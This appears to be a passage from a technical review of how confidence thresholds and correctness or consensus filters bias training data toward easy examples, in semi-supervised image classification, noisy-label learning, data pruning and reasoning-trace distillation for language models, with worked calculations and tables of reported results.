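Adaptive thresholds helped most on difficult tasks with few labels and made no real difference on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. They clearly hurt performance on SVHN, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute to the unequal numbers of each digit. FlexMatch treats a low count of confident predictions as a sign that a class is hard, but a rare class has a low count however well the classifier recognizes it. The rare class's threshold therefore stays low throughout training and lets in wrong labels.

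FreeMatch removes the fixed starting point of 0.95. Its overall threshold is a running average of the classifier's highest probability on unlabelled images. It begins at 1 divided by the number of classes and rises as the classifier becomes more confident. The threshold for class c is

t(c) = t_avg · p(c) / p_max,

where t_avg is the overall threshold, p(c) is a running average of the probability that the classifier gives to class c, and p_max is the largest of these averages. Wang and colleagues report reductions in error over FlexMatch of 13.59% on STL-10 with four labels per class and 1.28% on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, with 100 labels per class.

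Both methods estimate difficulty from the classifier's own predictions. Guo, Huang and Li (2026), in *When Noise Meets Long-Tail*, object that this signal cannot distinguish a class the model has learned well from one it predicts too often. They study image segmentation, which labels every pixel, in settings such as sonar and fog where some kinds of object are rare. Their thresholds combine each class's difficulty with a correction for the bias in the model's predictions. In one comparison, these thresholds raised recall on rare classes (the share of their pixels that the model finds) from 62.5% to 86.4%, and precision (the share of its rare-class predictions that are right) from 77.6% to 84.0%. A fixed threshold had therefore been excluding many correct predictions, which a better rule could recover without admitting more errors.

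### Small losses and the confusion of hard with wrong

Researchers who work with badly labelled data use a similar filter. In this setting every image has a label, but some labels are wrong. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks together. In each batch, each network picks the images on which its own training loss is smallest and passes them to the other network to learn from. The share of images that a network keeps in training pass T is

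R(T) = 1 − ε · min(T/10, 1),

where ε is the share of wrong labels. With 45% wrong labels, the networks start with everything and keep only 55% from the tenth pass onward.

Co-teaching relies on networks learning clean, easy patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so a large loss early in training suggests a wrong label. On handwritten digits with half of the labels replaced at random, it reached 91.32% accuracy, compared with 66.05% for ordinary training. Han and colleagues use two networks because a single network that selects its own training data would reinforce its own errors, much as in confirmation bias.

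The small-loss rule is a kind of confidence filter. The loss on an image is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the supplied label, so keeping images with a loss below 0.051 is the same as keeping those with p above 0.95. Here, though, the label comes from outside the model, so p may be low because the label is wrong or because the label is right but the image is hard.

Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, measured how poorly the loss separates wrong labels from right ones. They trained a small classifier on top of a large image model with fixed weights, using photographs of skin lesions from eight diagnostic classes with some of the labels deliberately corrupted. The loss distributions for correct and corrupted labels overlapped by 53% to 61%. The overlap was largest when 40% of the labels were wrong and each mistake replaced a diagnosis with a similar-looking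 one, such as melanoma with an ordinary mole. In that condition, 68.4% of the labels were right among the 60% of images with the smallest loss, compared with about 60% if the images had been picked at random.

The table shows how Co-teaching affected rare diagnoses in the same condition. It gives the percentage of test images in each class that each method recognised. The agreement filter keeps an image if a simple classifier trained on all the data predicts the supplied label.

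| Diagnosis | Training images with this label | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Agreement filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 6,705 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 58.2 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 3,323 | 48.6 | 83.9 | 52.9 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 628 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 55.5 |
| Dermatofibroma | 253 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 57.2 |
| Vascular lesion | 253 | 71.6 | 0.0 | 85.3 |
| Average of all eight classes | | 53.6 | 35.1 | 56.7 |

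Co-teaching's overall accuracy was still 68.1%, because common diagnoses dominate the test set. Vascular lesions are rare but not hard to recognise, since ordinary training found 71.6% of them, yet the small-loss rule erased them. Li and Wang saw no such collapse on a more balanced set of blood-cell images. The agreement filter rejects about 60% of the training images and still did better than ordinary training on all three rare classes in the table, so a strict filter does not always harm performance on rare cases.

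These results may not fully apply to networks whose weights are all trained. Li and Wang cite a typical overlap of 20% to 30% when the underlying image model also adapts to the task.

### Reliable labels that added little

Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026) tracked the effect of a 0.95 confidence threshold on each class in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*. Their dataset has 10,000 training photographs of the sky in seven groups, including clear sky, which is easy to recognise, and mixed cloud, which is ambiguous. They trained a classifier on a small share of the labels, added every pseudo-label with confidence of at least 0.95, and trained it further. The table also gives macro-F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1 that counts all seven groups equally.

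| Labelled share | Coverage of unlabelled images | Accuracy of accepted labels | Clear sky accepted | Mixed cloud accepted | Macro-F1 before pseudo-labels | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.5% | 94.6% | 71.5% | 4.3% | 0.556 | 0.573 |
| 3% | 43.9% | 97.4% | 81.2% | 6.2% | 0.648 | 0.629 |
| 5% | 53.9% | 96.6% | 86.3% | 10.3% | 0.655 | 0.654 |
| 10% | 57.9% | 97.6% | 91.4% | 15.9% | 0.669 | 0.675 |
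| 20% | 63.1% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 29.4% | 0.686 | 0.691 |
| 40% | 66.6% | 97.7% | 93.8% | 22.7% | 0.683 | 0.695 |

The filter behaved as the two-class calculation predicts. The labels it accepted were about 95% to 98% accurate, but it accepted most of the clear-sky images and few of the mixed ones. With 1% of the labels, clear sky made up 21.5% of the unlabelled images and 44.5% of the accepted ones.

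Macro-F1 rose in four rows and fell in two, by amounts similar to the variation between the five repeated runs. The gains may not come from the pseudo-labels at all, because the second stage also gave the classifier more training. Bou Dagher and colleagues therefore trained a control model for the same number of extra steps on the labelled images alone. Pseudo-labelling changed test accuracy by between −0.65 and +0.12 points compared with this control.

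They conclude that the pseudo-labels mainly repeated what the classifier had already learned. That is plausible, but a mismatch between the training and test photographs may also have contributed. With 20% of the labels, their figures imply that the first classifier correctly labelled about 88% of the unlabelled training photographs, compared with 72% of the test photographs. The test photographs seem to be harder or of a different kind, so adding training photographs may not improve test accuracy, whichever ones a filter selects.

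They also tried the reverse strategy of revealing the true labels of the images on which the classifier was least confident. With 40% of the images labelled, the F1 score on mixed cloud rose from 0.376 to 0.511. Overall accuracy rose only from 73.0% to 73.3%, partly because mixed cloud makes up 7% of the test set.

### Rescuing rejected images

Revealing true labels costs money. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, try to recover the rejected images without them. Many of these images lie near the boundary between two classes, where a classifier most needs examples. Their method keeps the threshold and adds a second, smaller network that outputs corrected probabilities for each rejected image. To train this network, they make a trial update to the classifier using the corrections and measure the effect on images with known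 or confident labels. The small network also learns to score each correction's usefulness, and only the highest-scoring images return to training.

They added this method to five threshold-based classifiers, including FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch, and tested each in six settings. Errors fell in all 30 comparisons, by an average of 1.49 percentage points. The gains were largest with few labels and close to zero in some easier settings, such as STL-10 with 100 labels, where FreeMatch's error fell from 6.18% to 6.15%. Many of the gains are smaller than the variation between the three runs, so the fact that errors fell in every comparison is better evidence than any single gain.

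On CIFAR-100 with 100 labels, FreeMatch's error fell from 38.08% to 34.94% when the method returned selected rejected images to training, but only to 36.59% when it picked those images at random. Returning the selected images with their original pseudo-labels gave a higher error than leaving them out, so the threshold had correctly excluded those labels, even though the images were useful. Hints for hard mathematics problems similarly keep the problem and replace the failed solution.

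### An exact bias in a simpler problem

Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, derives a formula for the damage that a threshold does in a regression. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much more schooling high earners have, but knows the incomes of only a few people. A classifier gives everyone else a probability p of being a high earner. The model for years of schooling Y is

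E[Y | G, X] = μ(X) + bG,

where G is 1 for high earners and 0 for others, X stands for controls such as age, μ(X) is their effect, and b is the difference the researcher wants. The shortcut is to replace G with a hard label h, which is 1 if p exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. With unlimited data, the estimate then settles at κb instead of b, where

κ = E[(h − E[h | X])(p − E[p | X])] / E[(h − E[h | X])²].

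Without controls, κ is the average p above the threshold minus the average p below it. If those averages are 0.97 and 0.30, the researcher finds only 67% of the true difference. The shortcut treats everyone below the threshold as a low earner, although 30% of them are high earners, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

The formula holds under three conditions. The effect b must be the same for everyone. The probabilities must be calibrated at every value of the controls, not just on average. And p must vary among people with the same controls, or the data contain no information about b. In a simulation that met these conditions, κ fell from 0.248 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.153 at 0.95, and the estimates agreed with the formula at all six thresholds tested. Using p instead of the hard label recovered the true value.

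FixMatch discards uncertain cases instead of labelling them 0, and Kurbucz also simulated that approach. At a threshold of 0.95, only 57 of 3,000 examples remained on average, and the mean squared error was 21.9, compared with 0.048 when using p directly. The formula predicts the bias poorly in this version. At a threshold of 0.75, it gives a squared bias of about 0.23, but the simulated value was 0.001.

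Thresholding can also do little harm. On American census data, where a richer set of features made the classifier more accurate, the hard-label estimate was about 92% of the true difference. This was closer than the estimate from p, which was affected by other errors in the calculation. The result concerns a regression coefficient rather than a classifier's accuracy, so we cannot use it to predict how a student will perform. It does show that a threshold can do harm even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

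### What carries over to language models

Confidence thresholds favour easy examples whenever a model is less confident on hard ones, so the same bias should arise when filtering language-model traces. For both image classifiers and language models, high accuracy in the kept set is weak evidence that the filter has not favoured easy problems. In both settings, a low confidence score can mean either that the output is wrong or that the problem is hard.

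Confirmation bias carries over mainly to self-improvement. In a single round of distillation, the student copies some of the teacher's errors, but the teacher doesn't change, so its confidence in those errors cannot grow. The drawback of a single round is that a problem the teacher's filter rejects is excluded permanently, whereas an image classifier reapplies its threshold throughout training, so an image it rejects early can pass later.

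Class-specific thresholds have no direct counterpart for mathematics problems, because the answers rarely form useful groups. In image classification, thousands of photographs share a label such as "mole", so the classifier can compare the sizes of its predicted classes. A developer can group mathematics problems by subject or measured difficulty instead, as *DART-Math* does with its sampling quotas, but no mix is a natural target. Every class in a balanced image benchmark deserves equal weight, while the right share of olympiad problems depends on what the student model will be used for.

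Missing data also affects image classifiers and language models differently. A classifier that gets no examples of a class may stop predicting it altogether, as happened with vascular lesions, but a language model that never trains on hard geometry problems can still practise much of the same algebra on easier ones. Results from image classifiers may therefore overstate the harm to language models from losing hard problems, at least when easier problems teach the same skills.

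The biggest difference from image classification is that a trace has many tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs, so it shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 0.999, a 100-token trace has a probability of 0.90 and a 1,000-token trace 0.37. To pass a threshold of 0.95, the longer trace would need an average token probability of about 0.99995. A threshold on whole traces would therefore favour short solutions, and so easy problems, even if the model assigned every token the same probability.

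Averaging over tokens removes this penalty but can hide a guess. A 1,000-token trace with one crucial token at probability 0.1 and the rest at 0.999 has an average of 0.997. Both scores also depend on wording. A model divides its probability among the many ways it could write the same solution, so a correct answer may score low only because there were many good ways to phrase it. A consensus filter avoids this problem because it compares only the final answers.

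## Whether the student needs the hard problems that the filter removes

A filter that favours easy problems harms the student only if the student would have learned more from the missing hard problems than from the easy ones that replace them. Researchers in data pruning study the closely related question of which examples a developer can drop from a dataset without lowering the accuracy of a model trained on the rest. Most of their experiments use image classifiers, but a few recent ones vary difficulty in distillation between language models.

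### How researchers score difficulty

A pruning method scores every example and keeps those with the highest or lowest scores. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) compares several scores for images. The EL2N score is the average size of the error that about ten briefly trained networks make on an image. The forgetting score counts how often a network learns an image during training and then gets it wrong again. The memorization score is the increase in a network's probability for the right label when the image is in its training set. For all three, a high score means a hard example.

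Pruning by these scores can work well. Networks trained on only the hardest half of CIFAR-10 or the hardest three quarters of CIFAR-100, as measured by EL2N, lost no accuracy. But when Sorscher and colleagues tested ten scores on the much larger ImageNet, most did poorly.

### Plentiful and scarce data

The same study explains when hard examples are worth keeping. Its theory uses a perceptron, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A teacher perceptron with direction T labels random inputs x with N coordinates, and a student tries to recover T. An example with label y (+1 or −1) has the margin

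m = y (T · x),

which is its distance from the teacher's boundary when T has length 1. A small margin means a hard example. If the starting pool is large relative to N, the student does best with the hardest examples. If the pool is small, it does best with the easiest. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained an image network on pruned versions of CIFAR-10.

When data are scarce, a student learns more from easy examples, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the student estimates T by averaging y·x over P examples. Each example adds its margin along T and random noise in every other direction, so the average has a signal-to-noise ratio of about m̄√(P/N), where m̄ is the mean margin. For normally distributed inputs, m̄ is 0.80 for random examples, 1.27 for the easier half and 0.32 for the harder half. With P equal to N, the student misclassifies about 29% of new inputs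 after training on random examples, 21% after training on the easier half and 40% after training on the harder half.

A student that learns by simply averaging its examples would learn more from easy examples at any dataset size. A student that instead looks for a boundary consistent with every label learns more from hard examples once it has enough data. By then it can already predict the labels of points far from the boundary, so only points near the boundary help it locate the boundary more precisely.

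A fine-tuned language model is very different from a perceptron that starts with no knowledge, so the perceptron result may not carry over. If it does, hard problems should help a student that already has the basics, while a weak student with little data may do better with easy ones.

### Pruning when a teacher supplies probabilities

Hard examples look less valuable when the student also learns from a teacher's probabilities. In *Distilling the Knowledge in Data Pruning*, Ben-Baruch, Botach and colleagues (2024) pruned ImageNet to a tenth of its images and trained students with and without the probabilities of a teacher trained on the whole dataset. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of test images whose true label is among the student's top five predictions.

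| Images kept | True labels only | With the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Hardest 10% by EL2N | 62.5% | 82.5% |

Random selection beat keeping the hardest images both with and without the teacher, although the teacher narrowed the gap from about 20 points to 5. Ben-Baruch and colleagues explain that many of the hardest images have wrong labels, ambiguous content or poor quality, and that such images make up a larger share of the kept set as it shrinks. The teacher's probabilities help because they spread over several plausible labels. When they kept at least half of CIFAR-100 and used the teacher, the pruning method hardly affected the results.

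This teacher could also pass on what it had learned from the discarded images. A student trained on finished text gets much less of this information, so random pruning may not work as well for it.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Medium-Difficulty Samples Constitute Smoothed Decision Boundary for Knowledge Distillation on Pruned Datasets*, argue instead for keeping images of medium difficulty. They rank images by the teacher's loss and find that a small student cannot reproduce the teacher's treatment of the hardest ones, so its class boundaries shift into neighbouring classes. Easy images are simple to fit but cover too little of each class. Their student trained on 70% of ImageNet was more accurate than one trained with ordinary distillation on all of it, and training took 30% less time. Their method also adjusts the teacher's outputs, so the choice of images may not explain the whole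 gain.

The forgetting score requires a record of the teacher's training, but developers usually have only the finished teacher. *Distill on a Diet* (2026) avoids this requirement by estimating how much each training image contributes to the results on validation images.

Average accuracy can hide poor results on some kinds of examples. *DRoP* (2024) reports that one pruning algorithm had the best average accuracy with two image networks but did very badly on its worst class. Random pruning did better on the worst class when it kept more images from the classes with higher error. Distillation studies that average over easy and hard tests could similarly miss a loss on hard problems.

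### Difficult examples for language models

Hard examples have a modest advantage in pruning experiments on reasoning traces. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) drew questions from a pool of 2.8 million in many subjects, had DeepSeek-R1 answer them, and fine-tuned students on equally large subsets chosen in different ways. One subset, "models disagree", contains questions on which DeepSeek-R1 and a model without long reasoning gave different answers, a sign of difficulty. Another favours long traces by keeping a trace of l tokens with probability (l/5000)^2.5, so a 2,500-token trace has an 18% chance of being kept. The table gives the average score on four tests in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

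| Student | Examples | Random | Models disagree | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 10,000 | 46.4 | 47.6 | 47.5 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 100,000 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 500,000 | 53.5 | 51.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 10,000 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 100,000 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 55.3 |

At the two smaller sizes, the disagreement subset beat random selection by 1.2 and 1.6 points for the Llama student and by about half a point for the Qwen student. At 500,000 examples, the disagreement subset fell almost 2 points behind. That reversal is doubtful because two of the four test scores at that size are identical to the scores at 100,000 examples, which could be a copying error. For Llama, the subset of long traces beat random selection by about a point at every size, but it also gave the student more training because it contains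 more tokens for the same number of examples.

Li and colleagues also trained the Llama student on 10,000 questions on which the two models agreed, which resembles a consensus filter with one vote from each model. The student averaged 45.8, compared with 46.4 for random questions and 47.6 for questions on which the models disagreed. The questions with disagreement gave the best result even though they probably contain more of DeepSeek-R1's errors, since at least one model must be wrong on most questions with real disagreement.

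A correctness filter also works only on questions whose answers a program can check. When Li and colleagues limited the disagreement subset to questions with reference answers of nine words or fewer, scores rose by about a point on MATH and fell on both tests of graduate-level knowledge. Some of the harm from a correctness filter may therefore come from restricting the type of question, apart from difficulty.

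Restoring balance across subjects does not always help either. Sampling equally from each one lowered the Llama student's average to 42.4, four points below random selection. Using ten times as many random examples raised the average by 3.9 points, a larger effect than any choice of difficulty had.

### Difficulty in on-policy distillation

Difficulty seems to matter even less in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the traces. Training makes a token in the student's text more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one.

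*Every Coin Has Two Sides* compared sets of 25,000 problems, with all other settings the same, and found that problems the teacher never solved were as useful as those it always solved. A random sample of that size led to nearly the same final accuracy, and the result held for every pair of teacher and student. A more extreme test used 8,000 grade-school problems in one run and 8,000 of the hardest problems from a competition-style collection in another. The two final averages differed by less than 2 points, and students in both runs achieved over 80% of the gain that the usual data produced. They generally trailed students trained on a mixed set of the same size, so variety in difficulty may help even if neither extreme is better than the other.

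They also sorted problems by the student's own four attempts. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

| Problems used for training | Student with 1.5 billion parameters | Student with 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.4% | 52.4% |
| Only those the student never solved | 41.4% | 52.1% |
| Only those it always solved | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| All except those it always solved | 42.0% | 52.8% |

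Leaving out the problems each student had mastered gave both students their best average, but the gains of 0.6 and 0.4 points are small enough to be due to chance.

The teacher's relationship to the student had a much larger effect than the difficulty of the problems. When a 7-billion-parameter teacher was built from the student's own starting model, the student nearly matched it. A more accurate 14-billion-parameter teacher built from a different model produced a much weaker student. Students whose teacher shared their starting model improved at mathematics even when every training prompt was about programming or science. This makes the small effect of problem difficulty less surprising.

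### Keeping only what two teachers both solve

A student trained on finished text cannot get a teacher's help on unsolved problems, and in this setting removing problems did lower accuracy. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, studied cross-teacher filtering, which keeps a problem only if both teachers being compared solve it. Researchers use this rule to give each teacher's student the same problems, much as *Imprinting* did with four teachers.

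Kajitsuka and colleagues used 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles such as sorting words and closing brackets, with about 150 training problems per task. They compared a small teacher with a large one, and a teacher that writes short reasoning with one that writes long reasoning. They trained four students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on each teacher's correct traces, first on all of them and then on only those for the shared problems.

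| Teacher | Correct traces | After filtering | Change in data | Student accuracy, all traces | Student accuracy, filtered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (14 billion parameters) | 1,769 | 1,684 | −4.8% | 67.5% | 65.7% | −1.8 |
| Large (72 billion) | 1,928 | 1,684 | −12.7% | 68.0% | 64.3% | −3.6 |
| Short reasoning (32 billion) | 1,919 | 1,790 | −6.7% | 68.1% | 64.9% | −3.2 |
| Long reasoning (32 billion) | 1,924 | 1,790 | −7.0% | 69.1% | 66.1% | −3.0 |

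Filtering removed the most data from the large teacher's outputs and lowered its students' accuracy the most. After filtering, those students scored lower than the small teacher's students, although both groups trained on the same problems. The large teacher's advantage came from solving more problems. On the bracket task, for example, it solved 90 problems and the small teacher solved 49, with only 44 in common. Filtering shrank the average gap between their students on this task from 18.5 points to 3.25.

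Kajitsuka and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller amount of data. That is plausible with so few examples, but the filter removed only problems that at least one teacher had failed, which were probably harder than average. The comparison has no control that removes the same number of problems at random, which would separate the two effects. Most scores come from single runs with about 100 test problems per task, so the fall across all four teachers is better evidence than any one row.

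The study also found that most students scored lower on MATH after distillation on traces for 4,539 problems that both teachers had solved. Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore recommend testing the untuned student first and distilling only where the teacher leads by at least 30 points. Gains were unreliable on tasks with gaps of 20 to 30 points.

### Weighting by the student's own pass rate

A different approach defines difficulty by what the student can do. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *PACED*, have the student attempt each problem eight times before training, calculate its pass rate p and multiply the problem's training loss by

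w(p) = p^α (1 − p)^β.

With the default α = β = 1, the weight is 0.25 for a problem that the student solves half the time, 0.11 for one it solves once in eight attempts, and zero for one it always or never solves. In general, the weight peaks at a solve rate of α/(α + β).

They favour the middle because of how training combines gradients from different problems. Each problem's gradient gives the change in the model's parameters that would reduce the loss fastest, and a training step follows the average over a batch. Gradients that point in similar directions add up, while unrelated ones mostly cancel. Xu, Sang and colleagues grouped problems by pass rate and divided the length of each group's average gradient by the spread of the individual gradients around it. This signal-to-noise ratio was highest at middle pass rates and fell towards both ends, roughly in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where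 p is the pass rate.

They argue that problems far beyond the student have little in common, and that problems it has mastered need only small corrections that differ from one problem to the next. Many problems of intermediate difficulty, however, expose the same gap in skill. In their theory, the best weight is proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, which gives p(1 − p).

They tested the weights on a 1.7-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher rewrote a stronger model's solutions, and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. For comparison, they tried a hard cut-off that kept only problems with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8. The last column shows how much accuracy the student lost on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

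| Training | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Points lost on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 11.5% | 7.6% | n/a |
| All problems equally | 76.8% | 21.2% | 17.0% | 2.9 |
| Pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8 only | 78.5% | 23.7% | 18.8% | 1.4 |
| Weighted by p(1 − p) | 79.4% | 25.1% | 20.6% | 1.4 |

The cut-off discards about half of the problems, yet the student did better than with all of them, and this improvement accounts for half to two thirds of the gain from the weights. Having less data cannot directly explain the improvement, but two passes over half the problems also take half as many training steps, and Kajitsuka and colleagues found that students in their MATH experiment lost less accuracy with fewer steps. With the smooth weights, the student trained for all the steps and still did slightly better than with the cut-off, which suggests that the choice of problems has an effect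 apart from the number of steps.

The traces could be part of the reason the hardest problems have low value. The teacher wrote them with a finished solution in view, and Lee and colleagues found that such traces can do the most harm on hard problems. However, the methods ranked in the same order in an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that trained on its own text.

Eight attempts also give a poor estimate of a hard problem's pass rate. If the true rate is 0.05, there is a 66% chance that all eight attempts fail and the problem gets zero weight. The method then drops the problem, as a correctness filter would, but does so on purpose.

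### Hard for the teacher and hard for the student

These results conflict less than they appear to, because a filter removes problems that are hard for the teacher, while the weights in *PACED* depend on what is hard for the student. If the pass rates in the worked example (0.9, 0.5 and 0.05) are the student's and the teacher is the same model, a correctness filter leaves easy, medium and hard problems with 62%, 34% and 3% of the data. The weights p(1 − p) would give them 23%, 65% and 12%. The weight is the filter's factor p multiplied by the fail rate, so it corrects the tilt toward easy problems without giving the hardest ones the largest share.

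Suppose a stronger teacher solves the same easy, medium and hard problems at rates of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.5. After filtering, they would make up 41%, 38% and 21% of the data, and the medium problems, which are the most useful by this account, would lose almost nothing. The filter's bias toward easy problems should therefore matter most when teacher and student are close in ability, above all in self-improvement, where Ding and colleagues saw accuracy stall as hard problems disappeared.

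The student's strength also matters, and in two studies weaker students gained more from hard problems. In *NaturalThoughts*, Llama gained more from difficult examples than Qwen, which was much better at mathematics before training (69.7% on MATH, compared with 49.1% for Llama). *DART-Math* also found smaller gains for students that already knew the subject well. The pruning theory suggests the opposite, but its data come from a single task, and a pretrained model may already know enough of the basics to benefit from hard problems.

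Data size explains some of the remaining differences between results. The on-policy comparisons of teacher pass rates, the *NaturalThoughts* subsets and *DART-Math* all hold the number of examples fixed. In these studies, changing the difficulty usually moved average scores by 2 points or less, apart from larger MATH gains for two small students in *DART-Math*. Cross-teacher filtering changes both size and difficulty, so its 3.6-point loss is an upper estimate of the harm from losing hard problems in that experiment. For a developer with 100 traces per task, the first concern is how many the filter removes. A developer with hundreds of thousands has enough data to select by difficulty, although random selection is hard to beat.

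The training method affects the answer as well. On-policy students lost nothing when they trained only on problems the teacher had solved every time, and in the experiment by Yu, Liang and colleagues, students that learned from text alone also did well on problems they had already mastered. *PACED* is harder to fit into this pattern because its weights helped in an on-policy setting too. The amount of training may explain the difference. The students in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* trained until their accuracy levelled off, with a learning rate (the size of each training step) 100 times higher than in *PACED*. If the students in *PACED* were still improving when training stopped, a cleaner signal would have helped them improve more in the same time, even if every mix of problems would eventually have led to a similar score.

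## Which teacher errors pass the filter

Restoring hard problems to the kept set also restores the problems on which the teacher is most often wrong. Every filter makes some mistakes, and a small error rate does far more damage where right answers are rare. Suppose that a filter accepts 95% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones. On a problem with pass rate c, it keeps right and wrong outputs in the ratio

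0.95c : 0.05(1 − c).

About 99% of the kept outputs are right when the pass rate is 0.9, but only half are when it is 0.05. The table applies this filter to the worked example from the first section, with 100 problems at each level and four attempts per problem.

| Problems | Pass rate | Right outputs kept | Wrong outputs kept | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 342 | 2 | 99% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 190 | 10 | 95% |
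| Hard | 0.05 | 19 | 19 | 50% |
| All | | 551 | 31 | 95% |

The hard problems supply under 7% of the outputs in this kept set but 61% of the errors. A developer who checked a random sample might well be satisfied, because about 95% of the outputs would be right. Extra attempts do not help, because they add right and wrong outputs in the same proportion. For 95% of the kept outputs on hard problems to be right, the filter would have to be 361 times as likely to accept a right output as a wrong one, and here it is only 19 times as likely.

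The calculation assumes that the filter makes errors at the same rate on every problem. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that rule-based checkers can reject equivalent answers and that superficial cues can sway model judges. Both faults are probably worse on hard problems, where answers tend to be more complicated and a judge may be unable to follow the solution. The table's figures for hard problems may therefore be too optimistic.

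### When the most common answer is wrong

A consensus filter has no reference answers, so which errors pass depends on whether the teacher's wrong answers agree. If the teacher makes a different mistake each time, wrong answers rarely agree and the filter removes them. But a mistake the teacher repeats can win the vote, creating a false majority.

Suppose a teacher gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. The remaining 20% of its answers are wrong and never match each other. With three samples, the chance that at least two are right is 3(0.3²)(0.7) + 0.3³, or 21.6%. The chance that at least two give that same wrong answer is 50%. If a filter keeps an answer only when at least two samples match, about 70% of the answers it keeps for this problem are wrong (50/71.6).

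| Rule | Chance that the filter keeps an answer | Share of kept answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, one sample | 100% | 70% |
| Two of three agree | 72% | 70% |
| All three agree | 15% | 82% |
| All five agree | 3% | 93% |

The two-of-three rule leaves the share of wrong answers unchanged, and stricter rules raise it. If the teacher gives a wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 30%, the odds of a wrong answer against a right one when all n samples agree are (0.5/0.3)ⁿ, which grow with n. If the percentages were reversed, 82% of unanimous answers would be right with three samples. Consensus increases the share of the teacher's most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. It also removes variety among the errors, so the student repeatedly sees the same mistake, which may be easier to learn than several different ones.

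Repeated self-training can entrench the mistake. If a model trains on answers that three of its own samples agree on, and then reproduces the proportions of answers in that data, its chance of answering this problem correctly falls from 30% to 18% after one round and to 1% after two. This confirmation bias is also known from image classifiers. Real training won't follow these figures exactly, because what a model learns on other problems also changes its answer to this one.

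### How often false majorities occur

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, had Qwen3-4B answer 29,434 mathematics problems eight times each. On 91% of the problems, at least half of the attempts agreed, and the shared answer was right 87% of the time. The model was unsure on 9,218 problems, meaning that no more than six attempts agreed. On 28% of these, no answer reached half the votes, and on the rest, the shared answer was right only 69% of the time. On one problem, six of the eight attempts made the same mistake.

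These figures also imply that a stricter threshold would still let through many false majorities. On the other 20,000 or so problems, at least seven attempts agreed, and by subtraction the shared answer was wrong about 7% of the time. A filter requiring seven votes in eight would pass all of these 1,400 or so cases, which make up roughly two fifths of all false majorities. Some of them may be due to errors in the reference answers.

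*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that majority votes are wrong much more often on harder problems. When a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model attempted each problem 16 times, its most common answer was right on 65.0% of 500 MATH problems, 49.4% of AMC problems and 19.2% of AIME 2024 problems.

In one method, a model trains on unlabelled test questions and gets a reward whenever its answer matches its own majority answer. This differs from distillation on finished text, but the labels come from the same kind of vote. On logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, the training lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. On mathematics it usually helped a great deal, raising Qwen3-4B's average over three tests from 21.0% to 65.5%. So a model can gain from its own votes even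 when many are wrong, provided enough of the others are right.

### Repairs for false majorities

Liao and colleagues use a second language model to turn the calculations in each trace into a short Python program, run it, and compare the result with the trace's answer. If the two match, the trace passes and gets several votes instead of one. Suppose that in the example above a trace that passes gets five votes, and that half of the traces with the right answer pass. For every 100 attempts, the right answer gets 30 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 90 votes. The attractive wrong answer gets 50 × (1 + 4b), where b is the share of its traces that pass. The right answer wins if b is below 20%.

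This beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons, across five models and three mathematics tests. The largest gain on AIME was from 15.8% to 20.8%, by the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, but that is only one or two more of the 30 problems. Checking changed the majority answer on 5% of AIME problems and 13% of MATH problems, so most of the wrong majority answers on AIME probably remained.

In the experiments, dropping unverified traces altogether was less reliable than extra votes, although it should do better in theory, since the right answer in the example would then win whenever b was below 30%. The checking model judged only 73% of that student's traces correctly, and across three students it passed between 41% and 59% of the correct ones. On a hard problem with one or two correct traces, such a checker can easily reject them all.

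The checking tool has to suit the task. For the logic puzzles, the second model translated solutions into constraints for a logic solver, and accuracy rose to 78.5%. The checking model does not have to be good at the task, since the one that wrote the Python programs scored 1.7% on AIME.

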